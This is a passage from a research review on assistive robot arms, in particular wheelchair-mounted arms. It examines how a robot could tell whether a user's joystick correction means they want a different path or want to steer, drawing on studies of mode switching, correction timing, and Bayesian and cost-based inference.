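Teegavarapu and colleagues looked at whether people do better than the robot after taking over. Eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, such as lifting a block. The researchers had separately trained a near-perfect policy for each task, which let them estimate the value of any action. In 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, the person's action was better than the one the robot would have taken. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended further from completing the task than it started.

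So the robot's own next action was often at least as good as the correction. One reason is that people took over when the robot's progress had stalled, not in response to single bad actions. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. A person can be right that the robot is stuck and still steer badly, especially when controlling a simulated arm that they see through two camera views.

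The estimates also favour one way of doing each task. If the reference policy grasps an object from the right, someone with a good plan to grasp it from the left may score badly. So a low score can't show that the person only wanted to steer. But it does undermine any algorithm that assumes the corrected path is better by the person's own weights, since much of what people do with the controls is neither what they want nor an improvement.

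### The reasons people gave

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked people why they had stepped in. Their 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could send it to a new position once in each. Most said they stepped in because the robot had stopped, was stuck against a wall or was going back over ground it had already covered. One participant's rule was to wait 10 to 20 seconds first, because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time.

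The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the more experienced participants. On average, their interventions did not significantly change how much of the tunnel the robot explored, yet they were as confident in their decisions as the more experienced participants. In one of the four tunnels, the robot explored more when left alone than after people intervened. One experienced participant admitted that if they had been more patient, the robot might have returned to the efficient route by itself.

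These answers fit the assumption that people step in because they believe something is wrong, even though they are often mistaken. None of the reasons Jiang and colleagues report is a wish to be in charge. But the simulation ended as soon as people chose a new position, so someone who wanted to drive the robot would have gained nothing by stepping in.

### What participants had been told to do

Participants in all of these studies were told what corrections were for. Jiang and colleagues asked participants to intervene when necessary to help the robot explore efficiently. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Wang and colleagues told people to guide the robot towards success whenever they chose, and promised extra pay for each successful trial, though everyone eventually received the full amount. A participant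 who grabbed the arm because they enjoyed steering it would have been ignoring the task and, in Wang and colleagues' study, would have thought they were risking money.

The participants also had little personal reason to want control. They were moving shapes, blocks and a tunnel robot, none of which they would need after the session. Wang and colleagues accepted only people who could stand for up to an hour, which rules out many people who use a wheelchair-mounted arm.

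The 9.8% figure for unnecessary corrections is therefore not an estimate of how often people correct a robot to have control. The true rate could be lower, since all of those corrections may have been mistakes or objections to the route. It could also be much higher for people who use their own robot arm at home and haven't been told to leave a working robot alone.

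## What happens when a correction is misread

Most learning algorithms misread a user's wish to steer as a complaint about the robot's path. A robot that hands over the steering whenever someone touches the joystick, and learns nothing from it, makes the opposite mistake of treating a complaint about its path as a wish to steer.

### A good path gets worse

Suppose the robot carries the cup 20 cm above the table, the height the user likes. One evening the user takes the joystick to bring the cup in themselves. They are watching the straw, not the height, and the cup drifts up to 26 cm. The robot treats the drift as a request for a higher path. To be cautious, it adjusts only halfway, so the next day it carries the cup at 23 cm.

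The user had nothing to fix the day before, but now the path really is wrong. At 23 cm the cup blocks the television, so they push it down to 20 cm. The robot correctly interprets this push as a path correction, but it again moves only halfway, to 21.5 cm. After two more corrections, the path is within half a centimetre of where it started. The user has had to make three corrections to undo the effect of one evening of steering. Because the robot's records now contain three genuine path corrections, anyone checking them would think the robot was right to treat pushes as requests to change the height.

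If the user instead steers every evening and always ends up at 26 cm, the robot's height after n evenings is 26 − 6 × (1/2)ⁿ cm. It reaches 24.5 cm after two evenings and 25.8 cm after five, approaching a height the user never chose.

Random drift would do less harm. If the user were as likely to end up 6 cm too low as 6 cm too high, the robot's height would average 20 cm, although it would be about 3.5 cm off on a typical day. Moving a tenth of the way after each correction, instead of half, would reduce that error to about 1.4 cm. But when the drift is always upward, the robot still reaches 26 cm with smaller steps, only more slowly.

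### Learning the shape of the joystick

The joystick gives the drift a direction. Chung, Styler and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Assistance in Action*, interviewed 11 people who had owned a wheelchair-mounted arm for 3.2 years on average. With an ordinary two-direction joystick, the JACO arm has four basic modes, and a button steps through them in a loop:

| Mode | What the joystick moves |
|---|---|
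| 1 | The gripper forward and back, left and right |
| 2 | The gripper up and down, and one wrist rotation |
| 3 | The other wrist movements, with the fingertips staying in place |
| 4 | The fingers |

No mode combines forward with up, so the user has to lift the cup and carry it forward in separate steps. Switching from mode 1 to mode 2 takes one press, but switching back takes three, so it makes sense to lift the cup once, a little higher than necessary, and then carry it across. When a user does this, the cup will usually be too high and hardly ever too low.

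The inconvenience of changing modes can also affect which route people take. Herlant and colleagues had people steer a dot around obstacles on a screen, with one mode for vertical movement and another for horizontal. One layout, which only five people tried, had a short diagonal tunnel and a longer way round. Nearly everyone took the tunnel when changing modes was instant, but when each change took a second, some went round because that route needed fewer changes. A robot learning from their routes could wrongly infer that they dislike narrow gaps.

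Similar effects appear with real arms. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach an arm by moving it by hand, using a gamepad or making gestures. The gamepad paths were more broken up because users had to divide each motion into separate commands. Yet when the robot replayed them, it dropped a peg into a bowl 99.2% of the time, compared with 88.0% for hand-guided paths. Checking only whether the task succeeded would not reveal that the robot had copied broken-up motion caused by the gamepad.

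Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, compared a joystick, a head switch and a sip-and-puff device with eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. The smoothness of the arm's path depended strongly on the device and on whether the person was injured. Two people who prefer the same path could therefore teach their robots different paths.

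Some devices also send commands the user didn't intend. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) studied a sip-and-puff device on which a soft breath and a hard breath mean different things. Fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one into the other. Their software works out which command the user probably meant and sends that one instead. Ten people tested it in a simulation and strongly preferred it to steering without help. But they were following a route the researchers had set, so the software could calculate which commands would be efficient. It would have less information for working out what a user meant if they were steering a cup wherever they liked.

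### Paths the user could not have shown

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, traced this kind of error to an assumption in the mathematics. A robot that learns from a person's path compares it with the other paths that the person could have made:

P(path | θ) = exp(−β × cost of the path) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all the paths the person could have made

Robots usually sum over every path the arm can follow. Suppose the robot is deciding whether the user wants the cup at 20 cm or 26 cm, and the user steers at 26 cm. Let the cost of a path be its distance in centimetres from the height the user wants, and let β = 1.

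| Heights the robot thinks the user could have managed | Probability of steering at 26 cm if they want 20 cm | Probability of steering at 26 cm if they want 26 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 26 or 32 cm | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 26 or 32 cm | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If the robot thinks the user could have managed 20 cm, a single delivery multiplies the odds of 26 cm over 20 cm by about 400. If it knows that 26 cm was the lowest they could manage, it learns nothing from the delivery and keeps the cup at 20 cm.

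Jonnavittula and Losey proved that this pattern is general, at least for a user who always picks the best path available to them. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates what its user can do becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. The robot can't learn the user's limits just by waiting, because people who are trying to teach it rarely make the worst motions they can. If a user can either tilt a mug or turn it over, and β is 5, the chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

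The researchers' method compares the user's path only with similar or simpler ones, such as those that fewer or steadier joystick commands would have produced. They tested it with ten students using a two-direction joystick. In one task, the students tried to teach an arm to carry coffee upright, but the arm tilted the cup whenever it moved across the table. A standard algorithm learned to tilt the cup. The new method came closer to what the students wanted, in this task and two others.

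This would help with the cup that drifts upwards, but the method still assumes that the user was trying to show the robot a path. Someone who steers the cup in a wide curve to the left, just because they enjoy it, moves it further left than any simpler version of the movement would. The method could infer that they like going left, and then move the cup further left than they did.

### The user still isn't steering

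The path gets worse, and the user who wanted to steer gains no control, because the robot follows the new path with α at 1, just as it followed the old one.

Some robots do give control back, but at the wrong times for this user. *SARI* (2022) describes an arm that learns tasks from its user's joystick commands over repeated use. The arm helps when the current commands resemble its recordings and hands control back when they don't. This suits people who want to do less, and one participant said approvingly that "by the end I didn't provide any assistance". But someone who wants to steer the cup along its usual route gives commands that closely match the recordings, so the robot takes over. Their repeated steering also makes the robot better at doing the task for them.

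The mathematical analysis in *SARI* shows the robot can also stop a user from reaching a new target close to an old one. The user pushes towards the new target, the robot pulls towards the old one, and the arm can come to rest where the two commands cancel, short of the new target by as much as α times the distance between the targets. If the user wants the cup 5 cm from its usual spot and α is 0.6, a limit the researchers set in one study so that people could always steer, the cup could stop 3 cm short. A target far from the old one causes less trouble, because the user's commands look unfamiliar and the robot gives way.

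An older method used for comparison failed more visibly. The robot's possible goals included a notepad and a roll of tape, but not the drawer the user wanted to open. The robot inferred with high confidence that the user was heading for the notepad, and they pushed against each other until the arm got stuck.

Mode switching puts the user at a further disadvantage in such a struggle. Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa point out in *Shared Control in Modal Teleoperation* that a robot can move in directions the joystick doesn't currently control. A user in mode 1 can push the cup left or right, but can't stop the robot from raising it.

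Completion times can hide struggles like these and the one over the fork in Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), the first report on their grasping experiment, describes a participant who often pushed against the robot's help but still finished sooner with it than with the method they preferred.

### A bad path stays bad

Suppose the robot carries the cup at 30 cm and the user wants it at 20 cm. The user pushes it down, but the robot interprets this as a request to steer, so it sets α to 0 and waits. The user has to bring the cup the rest of the way, switching modes as needed. The next day the robot starts at 30 cm again, and it will keep doing so however many times the user has corrected it. A robot that moved its path halfway to the user's preferred height after each correction would be at 21.25 cm after three.

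This mistake is especially awkward near the face. Suppose a fork is coming in 2 cm too high and the user corrects it. If the robot reads the correction correctly, it lowers the fork and carries on. If it hands over control instead, with the joystick in mode 1, the fork hangs in front of the user's mouth while they press the button once, lower the fork, and press three more times before they can move it forward again.

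The user must also get every command right. Three of the owners that Chung and colleagues interviewed found the wrist mode confusing or slow to learn, and a command given in the wrong mode could turn the fork or drive it into the user's lip. Someone with little movement below the neck can't push the arm away by hand. If the arm hands over control at this point, the user has to steer the most delicate part of the movement when they may have wanted only a small adjustment.

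### Giving up on eating with the arm

People may give up a task when steering the arm is too much work. The daily JACO users whom Herlant and colleagues interviewed often gave up on eating with the arm. One of them still complained of "too many movements" after using it for more than three years. According to Kronhardt and colleagues, people who tried the older Manus arm similarly complained that it was too slow and needed too many commands. Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa concluded from interviews with JACO users that nobody would eat with an arm that took, in their hypothetical example, an hour per bite.

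Other owners do use their robotic arms to eat, as did most of the arm users with ALS in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*. *The use of robotic arms for individuals with severe upper-limb disabilities* (Fortin-Bédard, Atigossou and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which people used their arms mainly for eating and drinking. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* summarises a 2019 study in which long-term JACO owners commonly used the arm to drink, prepare meals and eat.

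So mode switching doesn't generally stop people from eating with an arm, but these surveys may miss some people it does stop. Only 14 of the 32 people with ALS who received an arm answered the later questions, and those who had given up may have been less likely to reply. A person can also give up a task but keep using the arm, as Herlant and colleagues' three users did. They would count as satisfied daily users in a survey that asked only how often they used the arm.

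These people were steering their arms by hand from the start, so none of them gave up because a robot misread them. But a robot that wrongly hands over control also leaves its user steering by hand, in the middle of a meal. If the user then stops eating with the arm, someone else has to feed them. Fortin-Bédard and colleagues cite a study in which the Manus arm saved an average of 1.2 hours of human help a day, and a user who gives up a task needs some of that help again.

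### Which mistake costs more

| What the user wanted | What the robot does | Cost that day | Cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different path | Changes its path and carries on | A push | Little or none, once the path is right |
| A different path | Hands over the steering and keeps its path | The user must finish the movement | The fault returns, and the user may give up the task |
| To steer | Changes its path and carries on | The user doesn't get to steer | A good path gets worse, and the user has to repair it |
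| To steer | Hands over the steering and keeps its path | Extra time, which the user has chosen to spend | None |

A robot is rarely certain what the user wanted, so it has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the user wants to steer. Let A be the cost of changing the path when they wanted to steer, and B the cost of handing over when they wanted a different path. Handing over has the lower expected cost when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means:

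p > B ÷ (A + B)

Suppose a user would give up three minutes to avoid the first mistake, so A is 3. If they have a good hand joystick and can finish the delivery in one minute, B is 1, and the robot should hand over control if p is above 25%. If they use a sip-and-puff device and need 12 minutes, B is 12, and p has to be above 80%.

Severe impairment tends to make wrongly handing over control the worse mistake. In Nejati Javaremi and Argall's study, participants with spinal cord injuries found the joystick significantly harder to use than uninjured participants did, and one of them couldn't use it at all. But impairment may also make it worse for the robot to wrongly keep control. Someone who can do very little else for themselves may mind losing the steering more than someone who can still pick up a cup. The robot can't work out from a diagnosis how bad either mistake would be.

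Fatigue makes both mistakes worse. Nejati Javaremi and Argall note that the help a person needs can vary during the day with pain and tiredness, so a handover welcome in the morning may be exhausting at night. They also found that the arm's path was less smooth when injured participants found a task harder (r = −0.47). If tiredness has the same effect, a tired user's steering poorly reflects the path they want, and the robot does more harm by copying it.

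The harm from a misread correction also depends on the task. When the arm fetches a remote control, a few extra centimetres of height hardly matter and finishing the job by hand is fairly easy, so the main loss is the chance to steer, if the user wanted it. A meal has dozens of bites, each needing precision near the face, so a needless handover is a serious burden and a fault that keeps returning is worse. With a hot drink, both mistakes can be dangerous, because a badly learned path may bring the cup in too high and a tired user given control may tip it. Time pressure is another reason not to hand over control. Some wheelchair users in the Pittsburgh kitchen study said they might leave a task to a caregiver if they were in a hurry.

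### Do people stop correcting?

A user who finds that steering the cup makes the next day's delivery worse might stop using the joystick. They would then lose both the control they wanted and a way to fix real faults. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

The study by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence that people will keep correcting a robot that doesn't learn from them. They told participants that the robot was learning from each correction, but it followed a fixed programme and never improved. Participants missed fewer necessary corrections later in the session, so the lack of improvement didn't seem to discourage them. However, each correction still got a shape into the right hole, which participants thought would earn them money, and each participant attended only one session. Someone whose corrections make their own robot worse, week after week, has less reason to keep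 correcting it.

People adjust their input to what they think the robot has inferred. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), participants guided an arm to a goal, and in half of the interactions a display showed the probability the robot assigned to each goal. Participants gave less input when they could see the display. A drop in corrections can therefore mean things are going well, as it did for the *SARI* participant who no longer needed to help.

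Research on other devices shows that people abandon assistive technology when it is too much trouble. *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm* cites a review of 25 years of research in which, on average, 26% of adults with body-powered arm prostheses and 23% of those with electrically powered ones stopped using them. In *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation*, people who had lost one arm commonly gave lack of function, discomfort, tiredness and "too much fuss" as reasons. These prostheses didn't learn from their wearers, so the figures don't measure the effect of misreading a correction.

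A closer comparison, though from a very different group, is a device that changes after its user has got used to it. One autistic adult in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* stopped using a piece of technology partly because "the updates made it less user-friendly". A robot that revises its path after every push also keeps changing, and its user may not know why.

None of these studies followed people living with an arm that kept misreading their corrections. If such users did stop correcting it, the robot's records would not show whether they liked a cup at 26 cm or had resigned themselves to it. Wang and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a failure for correct behaviour when nobody corrects it.

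## How a robot could tell the two kinds of correction apart

### One push fits both explanations

When a user pushes the cup left, the robot can find cost weights that explain the push, but it can explain the push equally well as a wish to steer. Adding steering to the user's costs shows why:

total cost = cost of the path − s × seconds spent steering

Here s is how much the user values a second of steering. If s is 0, the user can only have taken the joystick to change the path, so the robot should look for weights that favour going left. If s is large, the user would have taken the joystick whatever the weights were. The robot can't tell from one push which is true, because a higher s and a stronger preference for going left both make that push more likely.

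In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which states what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants. A push to the left could therefore come from a user who wants the cup on the left, a user who wants it on the right but always does the opposite of what would help, or a user who wants nothing and pushes left out of habit.

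A robot has to add assumptions about what people want or how they choose, because behaviour alone can't supply them. Watching the person for longer isn't enough. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even this observer can't work out what the person wants. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough either, because the contrary user takes hardly any longer to describe than the sensible one (only two signs change), and the user who wants nothing is among the simplest explanations.

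It is reasonable to assume that users of a robot arm usually push towards what they want and let go when pushing no longer gains them anything. If so, more observations help, because once the robot takes the path it was shown, a user who wanted that path will probably let go, while a user who wants to steer will probably keep pushing. But the assumptions don't hold for everyone, since a user whose hand is slow to open may keep pushing without meaning to.

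No one appears to have published a test of whether a robot can tell these two users apart, but several studies suggest what the robot could look for.

### Pushes that no cost weights explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the closest existing method in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) and extended it in 2020. It addresses robots that have no feature for what the user cares about. Suppose a user pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot scores only the arm's height above the table. If the push also lowers the arm a little, an ordinary learning algorithm treats it as evidence that the user wants the arm lower.

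The method checks whether the push was an efficient way to bring about the change in the features. It works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k ÷ (2 × (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²))

The bars stand for the strength of a push, and k is the number of directions in which it can act. β̂ (beta-hat) is an estimate of β, which describes how closely the user's pushes follow the cost weights. Suppose k is 3 and the robot scores only height:

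| Actual push | Smallest push with the same effect on height | β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 newtons down, 0.5 left | 3 newtons down | 6 |
| 3 newtons down, 4 left | 3 newtons down | 0.09 |

In the second row, most of the push did nothing to the height, so the user probably had something else in mind.

To find out which values of β̂ count as high, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a JACO arm carrying a cup and told them what to correct, such as its distance from the table. β̂ was significantly higher when that feature was on the robot's list than when it was missing. From these recordings, the software can estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature the robot knows. Roughly speaking, it multiplies the usual update to the weights by that probability, so the robot learns as usual when the probability is 1 and keeps its old weights when it is 0.

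Another 12 people tried the method on a robot that carried the cup too high or gripped it at the wrong angle. When the robot had no feature for the fault, the new method brought its path significantly closer to the right one than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed significantly fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate it higher for understanding how they wanted the task done. This makes sense, because the method stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't help it find out what the user meant.

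This partly helps a user who only wants to steer. If they move the cup in ways that match none of the robot's features, β̂ will be low and their movements won't spoil a good path. But β̂ will also be low for a user who is moving the cup out of the way of the television, if the robot has no feature for that. That user needs a robot that takes the television into account, whereas someone who only wants to steer needs the joystick. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose their pushes.

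They suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. That would be a poor response to either user, especially the one who wants to steer, because the arm would ignore them. For robots that work on a task together with people, they suggest stopping to ask, which would suit an assistive arm better.

The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation. In a related test, 12 people guided the arm by hand to show it how to keep a cup away from their body. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from the person. Some of the movements also happened to stay far from the laptop, and from one of these the software inferred with high confidence that the person cared about distance from the laptop. The robot could make the same mistake with someone who moves the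 cup in a wide curve because they enjoy steering. Adding the other participants' movements reduced the confidence because some of them passed close to the laptop, but a single user who takes the same curve every evening would not provide that variety.

The opposite error also happens. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single movement was therefore not enough to infer confidently what the person wanted, although all 12 together made it fairly clear. Joysticks would probably make this error more common. Suppose the smallest push combines down and forward, but the user's joystick controls only one of these at a time. The user can't make that push, so their correction will look inefficient even if they care about the path. To avoid this, the software would have to compare the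 push with the smallest one available in the current mode.

### What the disagreement angle measures

Collier and colleagues propose that a robot could monitor the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement while the arm is in use. In their study, ratings for sense of agency tended to be lower when the average angle was larger. A robot might therefore treat a large angle as a sign that the user wants control.

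The angle rises in both cases, so a rise does not show which kind of correction the user is making. Suppose the arm is moving forward at an assistance level of 0.8 and the user pushes left at the same speed. The angle is 76° whether the user wants the cup on the tray or wants to steer, because the formula contains only two velocities and they are the same in both cases. The robot can also shrink the angle by lowering α without learning why the user pushed.

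If the robot now adopts the leftward path, the angle falls to 0° for both users. The user who wanted the cup on the tray can let go, but the one who wants to steer may keep pushing in the direction the arm is already going. A wish to steer then shows up as a lot of input with almost no disagreement. Collier and colleagues' measure is still useful because it shows whether the robot has guessed the user's path correctly.

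### Whether the user keeps pushing

If a user keeps giving input after the robot has adopted their path, that is probably the most direct sign that they want to steer, since it comes close to carrying out the counterfactual test. Bobu and colleagues describe the usual expectation that users stop intervening once they feel that the robot has changed course, so a user who continues has presumably not got what they wanted.

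A user who keeps pushing after the robot changes its path may still want a different path. From a brief push to the left, the robot may guess that the cup should go 10 cm to the left when the user meant 20 cm, or meant the tray. This user will push across the new path, while someone who only wants to steer will often push along it. The robot should therefore treat sideways pushes as further path corrections, at least until they stop changing the path.

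Physical limitations can also keep the joystick moving. A user with a weak or stiff hand may take several seconds to let go, and a tremor can move the stick slightly for as long as the hand rests on it. A robot could learn how long each user normally takes to release the stick by timing them after the arm has reached a place they chose, when they have no reason to keep pushing. Gopinath and colleagues' method for sip-and-puff devices overrides a command only when there is fairly high confidence that the user meant a different one, and a robot could be equally cautious about treating a lingering push as a request for control. It would have to keep its timings up to date, because the same user may take one second to let go in the morning and three at night.

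But people who want to steer often have to let go to change modes. A robot that took each pause as a sign of satisfaction would misread them, so it should count mode changes as input and wait a few seconds before concluding that the user is satisfied.

Users may also stop correcting the robot because they wrongly believe it has done what they asked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had 18 older adults give spoken instructions to a robot that scratched their arm, fed them apple sauce and wiped their forearm. In one version, the robot paused after each instruction and then carried on as before. Participants noticed this when they had asked it to scratch a marked spot, and rated the result very low. But when they had told it to wipe harder or more gently, most thought it had done so, and their ratings did not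 differ significantly from those for a robot that obeyed. The fact that a user has stopped correcting is therefore weaker evidence when the change is hard to perceive. The robot could help by announcing what it has changed, since participants found it easier to tell what was different when it did.

A user who wanted control may be content once the robot follows their lead. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that people often felt in control of assistive robots that adapted to their behaviour without an explicit command. One participant said, "I'm in control of the meal." Others preferred an explicit cue or a robot that behaved the same way every time. An arm user who feels in control as soon as the robot adopts their path will let go, just like someone who only wanted a better path. Confusing the two does little immediate harm, but the robot may learn a path that the user who wanted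 control never cared about.

### Adding up the evidence

Because continued input can have several causes, it should change the robot's estimate by a limited amount. Bayes' rule gives that amount. Suppose that 30% of a user's corrections are attempts to get control and the rest are path corrections. Suppose also that input continues after the robot adopts the new path in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. These numbers are only for illustration, as no one has measured them. If the input continues, then:

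P(control) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63

If the same thing happens on another occasion, and the robot is still estimating what this user generally wants, it starts from 0.63 instead of 0.3 and the probability rises to 0.87. If the input had stopped the first time, the probability would have fallen to 0.10.

The result depends heavily on how often input continues after an ordinary path correction:

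| User and robot | Input continues if the user wants control | Input continues if the user wants a different path | P(control) after one case | P(control) after two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| The robot often guesses the new path wrongly | 80% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| The user is slow to let go | 80% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| A tremor nearly always keeps the stick moving | 95% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

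After seeing the slow user let go slowly twice, a robot using the first row's numbers would estimate an 87% chance that the user wanted to steer. With numbers measured for that user, the estimate would be only 43%. For the user with the tremor, continued input doesn't help the robot tell whether they want to steer, so it has to rely on other signs.

The two cases also have to be independent. If a robot reads the joystick ten times a second and treats each reading as a new case, half a second of lingering input would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.998, even though all of that input came from one slow release. Two deliveries on different days are better evidence, but they still involve the same hand and joystick, so the percentages need to fit the user.

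The calculation treats the two motives as alternatives, but a user can want both a new path and control. The robot would do better to estimate the probability of each motive separately. Otherwise, strong evidence that someone likes steering would lead it to leave the path unchanged even when it was too high.

### Corrections on unrelated paths

If a user takes over when the arm brings a cup, when it fetches the remote control and when it opens a cupboard, they are unlikely to have found a separate fault in each path. Wanting to steer would explain all three corrections. A preference about the path is less likely if the corrections go in different directions and share no feature.

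But a single fault can affect many paths. If an arm always moves too fast or passes too close to the face, users will correct it in every task. The robot can check for such a fault by looking for a feature that the corrections change in the same way each time. If the user always slows the arm, the robot should first try moving more slowly. A user who distrusts the robot may also step in during every task without leaving a common pattern, so the robot can't distinguish distrust from a desire for control by counting the tasks with corrections.

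People may correct a robot more often because it is good, since they may expect more of a competent robot, as Wang and colleagues suggested after their shape-sorting study. As an arm improves, its user might therefore correct smaller and smaller faults in all kinds of tasks. A designer who looked only at the number of corrections and the shrinking faults could easily and wrongly conclude that the user just wanted control.

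If the user doesn't correct the robot in other tasks, that is weak evidence too, since they may want to steer only when drinking. A better test would compare several paths to the same cup, from the table, the worktop and the fridge. If the user takes over on all of them, and does so no less often after the robot has learned the paths they like, they more likely want to steer than to change the path. This test could take weeks, so it can't help with the first few corrections.

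### When the user steps in

A path correction should normally follow something the robot did, such as turning towards the laptop. A user who just wants to steer can step in at any time, even when everything is going well. The robot might therefore use the timing of a correction as evidence of its motive.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied the timing of 3,585 corrections that 120 people made in the same kind of shape-sorting task. They trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would step in, using seven measures of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the correct hole and how smoothly it moved. The network predicted corrections better than a version that used only the path's efficiency.

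Timing also helped to work out where the person wanted the shape to go. Using timing together with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it gave a better estimate than either kind of information alone, as long as the researchers left out corrections in the last tenth of the movement. With those included, timing made the estimate worse. Timing added nothing once the correction was over, because people usually let go of the arm close to the right hole.

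The study didn't test motives, but a similar model could identify corrections that the robot's motion doesn't explain. If the model estimated only a 1% chance of a correction at the moment the user made one, the user may have had a reason unrelated to the motion. The user may have wanted to steer, but could also have been reacting to a distraction, such as a ringing phone.

Teegavarapu and colleagues offer a simpler model that a designer could fit to each user. It has one probability of a takeover when the robot has made too little progress over the last few moments, and another when progress is normal. In a hypothetical case, one user takes over at 5% of the moments when the arm is stuck and 0.1% of the others, while a second user takes over at 5% of the stuck moments and 4% of the others. The second user's takeovers have little to do with whether the arm is stuck. This user may want to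 steer, or may dislike the arm's route even when it is making good progress.

The robot must also take the user into account when it interprets timing. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, some novices began to step in for inefficiency alone as they gained experience, so an earlier takeover can mean that the user has become better at spotting problems. If someone needs four seconds to start a correction with a sip-and-puff tube, the arm may be moving well by the time the correction arrives. The robot should therefore look for a cause at least four seconds back, when the cup may have been passing the laptop.

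A user who takes control when the robot is 10 cm from their lips, whatever path it took, gives a clearer sign of wanting control. But they may want to do the last part themselves, distrust the robot near their face, or have found that it always comes in too high. The robot could test the last explanation by matching the user's approach and seeing whether they still take over.

### Offering control

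Handing over the steering to see whether the corrections stop would not show why the user was making them. They will stop regardless of the reason, because at an assistance level of 0 the robot makes no movements for the user to correct. The user will drive the arm whether they wanted the cup on the tray or wanted to steer.

The robot can learn more from what users do after a correction. Those who want to steer have a reason to keep control, while those who wanted a different path have a reason to hand it back once the cup is clear of the television, provided that handing back is easy and they expect the robot to carry on from there. On later deliveries, the robot could start by showing its planned path and then offering control. A user who likes the path but still accepts control wants to steer, while one who declines and then pushes the cup left halfway through probably objects to the path.

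A user may also decline an offer because accepting it is too much trouble. In Collier and colleagues' dial experiment, participants didn't use the dial in 66.7% of trials, perhaps because it took too much attention. An arm user who ignores an offer while trying to keep a cup level may still want control very much.

The user also has to notice the offer. In another part of the same study, most participants could tell two assistance levels apart when they differed by 0.2, but not by 0.1. If a robot lowered α from 0.5 to 0.4 without telling the user, and the user's behaviour didn't change, the robot would have learned almost nothing.

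*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes a robot that works out which object a user wants. Joystick commands reveal more about the goal in some control modes than in others, so the robot selects the mode in which the user's next command should reveal the most. A robot could similarly test whether a user wants to steer by choosing the response that will make users who want control behave most differently from those who only want a different path. After a first push, that usually means adopting the user's path and continuing to steer for a moment, because both kinds of user would behave alike if the robot handed over control at once. However, users who want control may resent the test, which also delays their getting it.

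### Asking

A robot can ask which kind of correction the user meant, which takes a few seconds, while working it out by observation might take weeks. In the study with older adults, the robot that replied to spoken instructions asked a clarifying question after 17% of the things people said. All the participants were positive about these questions, and one said that if the robot doesn't understand, they want to know. Participants were more divided about whether the robot should confirm what it was about to change, which one thought might become annoying over time.

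These participants each attended only one session, and answering was easy because they had just spoken to the robot. Many arm users would find answering harder. Some people with ALS can't speak, and a user whose only input is a joystick or breath tube may have to stop steering to answer. Others, like one participant in the feeding study, dislike being asked at every step.

The robot can save effort by asking each question at the right time. It needs to ask right away whether the user wants to steer, and a yes-or-no answer is enough. It can wait until the cup has arrived to ask whether they would like a different path next time. Keeping the questions separate also helps when a user wants both. If the robot asked "Did you want a different path, or did you want to steer?", that user would have to pick one, and the answer would be misleading.

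The more a user stands to lose from a wrong guess, the more trouble a question is worth. Take the earlier example of a user who would give up three minutes to avoid losing the steering, and who needs 12 minutes to finish a delivery with a sip-and-puff device. If there is a 0.63 probability that they want control, the robot's better guess is to keep steering, with an expected loss equivalent to 0.63 × 3, or about 1.9 minutes. A question that reliably gets a true answer is worth asking if it is less trouble to the user than losing that much time. If the user has a good joystick and could finish in one minute, the better guess is to hand over control, and the expected loss is only about 22 seconds. The robot should then ask only if answering is quick, and it should remember the answer to avoid asking again at every bite.

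Users' answers can also be wrong. Someone may, to be polite, say the path was fine, or may not know why they reached for the joystick. If a user says they don't want to steer but keeps taking over on paths they have approved, the robot should give more weight to what they do, or at least ask again.

### How to test the signs

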